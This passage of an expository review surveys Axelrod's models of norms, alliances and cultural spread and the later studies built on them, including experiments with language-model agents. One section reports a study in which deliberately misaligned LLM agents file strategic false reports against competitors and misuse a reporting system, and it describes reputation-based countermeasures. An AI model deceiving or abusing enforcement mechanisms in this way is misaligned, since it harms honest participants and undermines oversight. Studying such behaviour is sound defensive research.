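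Both studies let every player see every other player. *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks* (Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi, 2011) places 50 players on networks where only neighbors can punish one another. To punish Bob for ignoring Ann's defection, Carol must be linked to both of them, so the metanorm depends on triangles of acquaintances. The paper's mathematical analysis suggests that more triangles make a stable norm more likely. Adding neighbors without adding triangles makes a stable norm less likely, presumably because the extra neighbors deter Ann without giving Bob more witnesses. This fits an older concern, which Prietula and Conway attribute to Lichbach, that metanorms work only in small, close-knit communities.

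### Do people punish non-punishers?

Prietula and Conway also cite the social theorist Jon Elster, who noted that there seem to be few documented cases of metanorms. Kiyonari and Barclay (2008), in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, looked for them in three experiments in which people played a cooperative game and could then reward or punish one another. Participants did not punish those who had failed to punish free riders or reward those who had punished free riders, and they didn't approve of punishers more than non-punishers. They did reward those who rewarded cooperators and punish those who didn't. This is direct evidence against Axelrod's link, at least among strangers in a laboratory.

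*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (2012) compares two ways of organizing punishment. Under peer punishment, players pay to punish particular individuals. Under pool punishment, they pay in advance into a fund that punishes offenders. Most players cooperated under every arrangement. Allowing punishment of non-punishers did not significantly change cooperation under peer punishment, but it raised cooperation under pool punishment. When players could choose between the two systems, it also led more of them to choose the pool. However, the extra punishment was costly and lowered efficiency, both under pool punishment and when players could choose.

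A shared punishment fund makes non-punishers easy to identify, because they are the people who didn't pay into it. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (2017) explains why it can help to punish them first. Suppose four people each have one token and can keep it or give it to a fund that punishes only those who keep theirs. If three contribute and each token in the fund takes more than a third of a token from the holdout, the holdout ends up worse off than the contributors, so contributing is the better choice. The fund can then punish people who break the original norm. But someone who contributes alone loses a token, so the fund needs enough support to get started.

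People also have norms about how to punish. Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people how appropriate they considered different responses to a norm violation. In societies where people considered physical confrontation and ostracism less appropriate, they tended to consider gossip more appropriate. Such norms restrain punishment, whereas Axelrod's metanorm encourages it. Galan and Izquierdo also mention research suggesting that people enjoy punishing wrongdoers, a possibility Axelrod's model leaves out. If they do, they may not need the threat of punishment to make them punish others.

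### Language models in norm games

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) describes an early experiment with language models. The experiment gave each of seven copies of GPT-4 a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness in words, such as "5 out of 7". Each agent either took a test worth about 50 points or cheated for about 30 more. The agents then discussed the results, when an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. These payoffs are ten times Axelrod's, except that cheating did not take points from the others.

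Horiguchi and colleagues ran ten discussions for each combination of high and low traits. Punishment was most common when both traits were high, but in two of those ten discussions almost everyone cheated and the agents punished whoever punished cheating. They call this a type of metanorm, though it punishes enforcement, whereas Axelrod's punishes the failure to enforce. They also applied selection for 40 generations, and both traits circled around middling values. The experiment could not test the weakness that Galan and Izquierdo found, because the game revealed every instance of cheating to everyone.

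Axelrod's players cannot make false accusations, because every punishment in his games falls on someone who really defected or failed to punish. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) dropped this restriction in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. Their language-model agents competed for 15 rounds in simulations of social media marketing, chatbot services and a shared fishery, and could report one another for breaking the rules. Half the agents were bad actors. The researchers had trained some of these on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and had prompted others to win at all costs or to misuse the reports. They repeated each setting eight times.

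At first, any report removed its target from the game. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the harmfully trained agents filed many false reports against competitors, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, these agents reported mostly real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt suggest this was strategic, since overfishing by others reduced these agents' own catch, whereas removing any competitor helped them in the other simulations.

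Reporting cost the agents nothing, so the difficulty was too much punishment rather than too little. Ye and Steinhardt tried removing agents whose reports a checking model rejected. This worked very well against agents told to abuse the system, but it also removed honest agents who had made mistakes. In one setting it did worse than removing agents at random. Their most reliable method gave each agent a reputation, which determined how much its reports counted. An agent with v accurate and f false reports had a reputation of

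(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets the severity of the penalty. With k = 3, a new agent's reputation falls from 2/3 to 1/3 after one false report and to 1/6 after two. The rising penalty stops agents from hiding false reports among accurate ones. This method came first or second in 11 of 12 settings.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, question whether the agents in such experiments have norms. They argue that the results mostly follow from the payoffs that researchers give the agents, and they propose three tests for a norm. Behavior must become more uniform across the group. It must depend, now or in the group's past, on members' power to reward or punish one another. And repeated runs under similar conditions must be able to settle on different behavior, as countries have settled on driving on different sides of the road. They find that a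 group of language models that agrees on a name for an object can pass all three tests. But if the researchers awarded points for matching names, the result reveals little about what the models would do without the points. The objection matters less for Axelrod's games, because he wanted to know what follows from given payoffs and his players have no other motives.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) tried to separate norms from incentives by asking agents about their expectations in *Behavior is Not Enough*. Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four, choosing how much of a 10-point endowment to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60% and was split equally, so each point contributed returned only 0.4 points to its giver. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what others typically gave and what amount was socially acceptable. They used four small language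 models, with ten runs per condition.

The agents came to agree more closely on what others did than on what others ought to do. When an agent contributed more or less than the amount it had called acceptable, it usually moved toward that amount in the next round, though this did not hold for GPT-4o-mini. But asking the agents for their views raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points in all four models, partly because the agents saw their earlier answers when making later choices. The answers therefore can't show what the agents would have expected if they hadn't been asked.

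*NormGym* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can learn a community's unfamiliar norms through interaction. The agents learned from their own violations but not from watching others break or follow the rules, and training barely improved their ability to learn by watching. Social proof, one of Axelrod's supports for norms, would therefore have little effect on such agents, and they would learn almost nothing from seeing another agent punished.

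## How alliances and shared cultures form

Unlike players in the norms game, who start with no friends or enemies, states and companies usually have both, and these ties affect which side they take in a conflict. In *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation*, Axelrod and Bennett (1993) asked how such actors would divide into two camps. Their paper became "Choosing Sides", the fourth essay in Axelrod's book.

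### Choosing between two camps

In this model every actor has a size, such as a country's military and industrial strength. Every pair of actors has a propensity, a number for how willing the two are to be on the same side. It is positive for friends and negative for enemies. The distance between two actors is 0 if they belong to the same camp and 1 if they don't. An actor's frustration is a sum over all the other actors:

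frustration = sum of (other actor's size × propensity × distance).

A large friend in the other camp adds a lot to an actor's frustration, and a large enemy there reduces it. Actors can change camps one at a time, and only if the move lowers their own frustration.

To find out where the switching ends, Axelrod and Bennett borrowed the idea of energy from physics. The energy of an arrangement is the sum of all the actors' frustrations, each multiplied by that actor's size. If Italy changes camps, only the distances between Italy and the other countries change, and each of these counts twice in the energy, once through Italy's frustration and once through the other country's. If propensities are mutual, the two effects are equal, so the energy changes by twice Italy's size times the change in Italy's frustration. Any switch that reduces a country's own frustration therefore lowers the energy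 of the whole system. Because there are only so many ways to divide the countries, the switching must stop at a local minimum, an arrangement whose energy no single switch can lower. *Axelrod and Bennett's model of competing bimodal coalitions* notes that these arrangements are also equilibria in the game-theoretic sense.

The proof depends on propensities being mutual. If a small country wanted to be on the same side as a large country that wanted to avoid it, the large one could keep switching sides and the small one could keep following it forever.

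A stable arrangement can still put enemies in the same camp. For example, three countries of size 1 might all dislike one another, with propensities of −1. If all three are in one camp, every distance is 0 and so is the energy. If one moves to the other camp, it is separated from both of the others, and each of these two pairs contributes −1 twice, so the energy falls to −4. The two remaining countries are still enemies, but neither can gain by moving, because it would only exchange one enemy for another. With a third camp, all three could separate and the energy would fall to −6, but the model allows only two.

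### Europe in 1936 and the Unix companies

Axelrod and Bennett tested the model on 17 European countries, using data from 1936. They scored each pair of countries on five equally weighted factors: ethnic conflict, border disputes, recent wars between the two, religion and type of government. They measured each country's size with an index of population, industry and military strength. They then calculated the energy of all 65,536 ways to divide the countries into two camps.

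Only two of these arrangements were local minima. One put Britain, France, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Denmark, Greece and Yugoslavia against Germany, Italy and the other eight countries. This is close to how the countries lined up in the war. The two errors were Poland, which Germany invaded in 1939, and Portugal, an old ally of Britain. The other minimum had the Soviet Union, Greece and Yugoslavia facing everyone else. The model does not predict which of the two will form, since that depends on how the countries are aligned at the start.

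The fit is unlikely to be luck. Only 154 of the 65,536 possible arrangements come within two countries of the right answer, so a pair of random guesses would include one that close about once in 200 tries. Hindsight is harder to rule out. Axelrod and Bennett knew how the war had gone when they chose the five factors, although weighting the factors equally left them little room to adjust the result. The model also does not explain timing. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and joined the Allies only after Germany attacked it in 1941, but its propensities in the model never change.

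The second test, in the essay "Setting Standards", concerns nine computer companies that in 1988 had to choose between two alliances, each backing its own version of Unix. Axelrod, Mitchell and colleagues assumed that a company prefers a large alliance but does not want rivals in it, especially close ones. This model also had two stable arrangements, one of which put every company except IBM in the alliance it actually joined. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nine companies can divide in only 256 ways, and two random guesses would include one at least this accurate about once in 13 tries.

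In *Comment on “A landscape theory of aggregation”* (1998), the physicist Serge Galam argues that the model does not contain most of the results claimed for it, and he offers a different model in its place. The argument that switching must end in a local minimum still holds, as anyone can confirm by checking the algebra. The historical fit is easier to dispute because it depends on how the researchers scored the propensities and on the rule that every country must take a side. Sweden and Switzerland, which stayed neutral throughout the war, were not among the 17 countries.

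### Alliances that grow out of fighting

Axelrod and Bennett took friendships and enmities as given, but in "Building New Political Actors" Axelrod lets them develop. Ten states stand in a circle, each with a starting wealth between 300 and 500. Every year, three states picked at random may each demand tribute from a weaker one. The target pays 250, or all it has if that is less, unless it would lose less by fighting. In a fight, each side loses a quarter of the other side's wealth. If a state with 400 fights one with 300, they lose 75 and 100 respectively, so the gap between them grows from 100 to 125.

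States also have a level of commitment to one another, which starts at zero. It rises by 10 percentage points when one pays the other tribute or when the two fight on the same side, and falls by 10 when they fight on opposite sides. When a war breaks out, an adjacent state joins the side it is more committed to and contributes a share of its wealth equal to its commitment. States that have fought together are therefore more likely to do so again. By year 50 of one run, the ten states had split into groups of six and four, with no commitments between the groups. The rules don't fix the number of groups, but they push the states toward two because every war has two sides.

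Commitments could also ruin the strongest state. In another run, state 5 was the richest for centuries. In year 911, state 10 attacked state 9. State 5 had only a 10% commitment to state 9, so it sent a tenth of its forces and lost little. But fighting alongside state 9 raised that commitment to 20%, so state 5 sent a fifth of its forces to the next war. Between 915 and 918, all ten states fought in five more wars, each more destructive than the last, and the wealth of the leading states collapsed.

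This collapse happened in one of five runs, and the other four went quite differently. Axelrod recommends several dozen runs, so these five show that such a collapse is possible but give little evidence of how common it is.

### How cultures spread

The states in these models gain and lose partners but do not become more like them. The book's last essay, "Disseminating Culture", is about people who grow more alike whenever they interact. Axelrod asks why their differences don't all disappear. Social scientists already had several answers, including geographic isolation, fashion, and groups that deliberately set themselves apart. He wanted to know whether differences could survive without any of these.

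He describes a culture as a list of features, such as language, religion and style of dress. Each feature can take one of several traits. In his main example there are five features with ten possible traits each, so five digits describe a culture. A hundred villages, each with a random culture, occupy a grid of 10 by 10. The program then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a village at random, and one of that village's neighbors to the north, south, east or west.
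2. The two interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they have the same trait.
3. If they interact, the village copies its neighbor's trait on one of the features where they differ, chosen at random.

One village in Axelrod's example has the culture 82330, and its southern neighbor has 67730. They share the last two of their five features, so they interact with probability 0.4. If the village copies the neighbor's first trait, its culture becomes 62330. They then share three features, and the probability rises to 0.6.

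Neighbors with nothing in common never interact, so the process stops when every pair of neighbors is either identical or completely different. In Axelrod's sample run, this took about 81,000 repetitions and left three cultural regions. In 100 such runs, the median was also three, but 14% ended with a single culture and 10% with more than six.

More traits per feature led to more regions, as Axelrod expected, but more features led to fewer, which he did not expect. The table gives his averages over ten runs per setting, along with the probability that two neighbors have nothing in common at the start, which is (1 − 1/q)^F for F features with q traits each.

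| Features | Traits per feature | Neighbors with nothing in common at the start | Average number of regions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 71% | 20.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 59% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 15 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 15 | 36% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 35% | 1.0 |
| Axelrod's other four settings | 5 or 10 | 33% or less | 1.0 |

Each additional feature gives two neighbors another chance to have something in common, and one shared trait is enough for them to begin influencing each other. Increasing the number of possible traits for each feature makes a match on any one feature less likely. Contact over longer distances also reduced the number of regions. The average across the nine settings was 3.4 regions when villages had four neighbors, 2.5 with eight and 1.5 with twelve.

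### Why large territories end up more uniform

The most surprising result was that the number of regions fell once the territory grew past a certain size, and Axelrod at first suspected a programming error. With 5 features and 15 traits, the average number of regions rose to about 23 on a 12-by-12 grid, then fell to about six on a 50-by-50 grid and about two on a 100-by-100 grid.

Part of the explanation is that large regions tend to absorb small ones. In a row of six villages, where the four in the west have culture 11111 and the two in the east have 11112, only the two villages at the border can change. Whenever one of them copies the other, the border moves one place east or west, until it reaches an end of the row and one culture has disappeared. The border starts closer to the eastern end, so the larger culture takes over the row about 70% of the time, even though no village prefers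 the majority's traits.

A border between neighbors can therefore last only if they have nothing in common, and even then it may dissolve before the process stops. A village that is still copying traits from neighbors on its own side may pick up one that matches the village across the border, and the two can then interact. Large territories take much longer to settle than small ones, so their borders have more time to dissolve in this way.

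### Rebuilding the model

In *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996), Robert Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues tested these results with Sugarscape, a program Epstein and Axtell had built for other purposes. It simulates a world whose inhabitants move about, eat, trade, reproduce and fight. Axtell switched off most of these activities and added Axelrod's rule for copying traits. The researchers then compared the two programs under 12 conditions and required their results to be statistically indistinguishable.

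Axelrod's program and Sugarscape agreed under 11 of the 12 conditions, but on a grid of 20 by 20, Axelrod's program left an average of 16.25 regions and Sugarscape left 9.23. The researchers traced this to a difference they had thought too small to matter. Axelrod's program picked a village at random each time, so some villages had several turns before others had one. Sugarscape gave every village one turn, in random order, before any had a second. When Axtell changed Sugarscape to Axelrod's method, the programs agreed under all 12 conditions. Axelrod's surprising result, that the number of regions falls on larger grids, held with either method, but the exact numbers depended on a detail with no obvious social meaning.

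Sugarscape also made it easy to study the effect of movement. Axtell and colleagues let 100 agents wander over a larger grid in search of food and copy traits from agents they met. With 5 features and 15 traits, an average of 1.1 cultures survived, compared with 21.3 regions when agents didn't move. When the program paired agents at random regardless of location, all ten runs ended with a single culture. Diversity in Axelrod's model therefore depends on agents staying in place as well as on their interacting more with similar agents.

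### A sharp transition, and some proofs

Axelrod tried only a few values for the number of traits. Castellano, Marsili and Vespignani (2000), in *Nonequilibrium Phase Transition in a Model for Social Influence*, varied it systematically on large grids and found a sharp transition. A single culture took over nearly the whole grid when the number of traits was below a threshold, but the grid broke up into many small regions when it was above. Axelrod's finding about large territories therefore holds only below this threshold, where his setting of 5 features and 15 traits appears to fall. Above it, a larger territory has room for more regions.

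Simulations of villages arranged in a line had suggested that the outcome depends on whether traits outnumber features, and mathematicians later proved part of this. In *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited*, Lanchier (2012) proved that with two features and two traits, regions of shared culture keep growing without limit. He also proved that when traits sufficiently outnumber features, the line freezes into fragments whose number is proportional to the population. These proofs confirm that the same copying rule can produce either outcome, but they do not explain Axelrod's grid. Diversity survives more easily on a line because influence cannot pass around a blocked border. Axelrod's large grids ended up nearly uniform with 15 traits and 5 features, even though traits outnumbered features.

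### What random change does to diversity

In Axelrod's model, villages change only by copying, whereas real cultures also drift, as languages do. A journal reviewer asked Axelrod to add drift. He tried, but found the results too complicated to describe coherently, and the journal let him leave the problem for later research.

Axtell and colleagues remarked that if traits change at random, however rarely, Axelrod's culture model tends toward a single culture in the long run. Borders between regions last only while the neighbors on either side have no traits in common. One random change can give two such neighbors a shared trait, after which they can interact and become identical. Another random change rarely separates them for long, because the village that changed is still similar enough to its neighbors to copy them.

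Klemm and colleagues (2003) showed in *Global Culture* that when random changes were rare, diversity collapsed into a single culture, as this argument predicts. When they were frequent, new differences appeared faster than copying could remove them, so no culture could take over. The rate needed to maintain diversity falls as the population grows, so a very large population can remain diverse even if random changes are rare. But unlike in Axelrod's model, villages keep changing and don't form stable regions with lasting borders.

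Later researchers looked for a rule that would let stable regions survive drift. In *Homophily, Cultural Drift, and the Co-Evolution of Cultural Groups*, Centola and colleagues (2007) let simulated people drop neighbors with whom they had nothing in common and form ties with others. Distinct groups then survived under some conditions, because people who are no longer in contact cannot influence each other, even if a random change gives them something in common.

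In *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, Flache and Macy (2011) changed how influence works in Axelrod's model. Axelrod's villages copy one neighbor at a time, so a single eccentric neighbor can pass on a new trait. Flache and Macy had people respond to several neighbors at once and follow the more common trait. A person who changes at random then usually changes back, and a chance similarity to someone across a cultural border has little effect on a person whose contacts are mostly on their own side. Diversity became much more robust than in Axelrod's version, but for a less attractive reason, since groups stayed distinct by suppressing innovation among their own members.

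All these simulations start from random cultures, in which a person's trait on one feature is unrelated to their traits on the others. Valori, Picciolo and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling Long-Term Cultural Diversity and Short-Term Collective Social Behavior*, started instead from survey data on the scientific beliefs of thousands of Europeans. The answers were correlated, so that people formed groups and subgroups with similar beliefs. In models of social influence that started from these answers, people converged within separate groups, and much more diversity survived than with random starting cultures. Axelrod's random start may therefore make cultures look more fragile than they are. But the survey supplied only the starting point. To test whether people influence one another as the model assumes, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and record whom they talk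 to.
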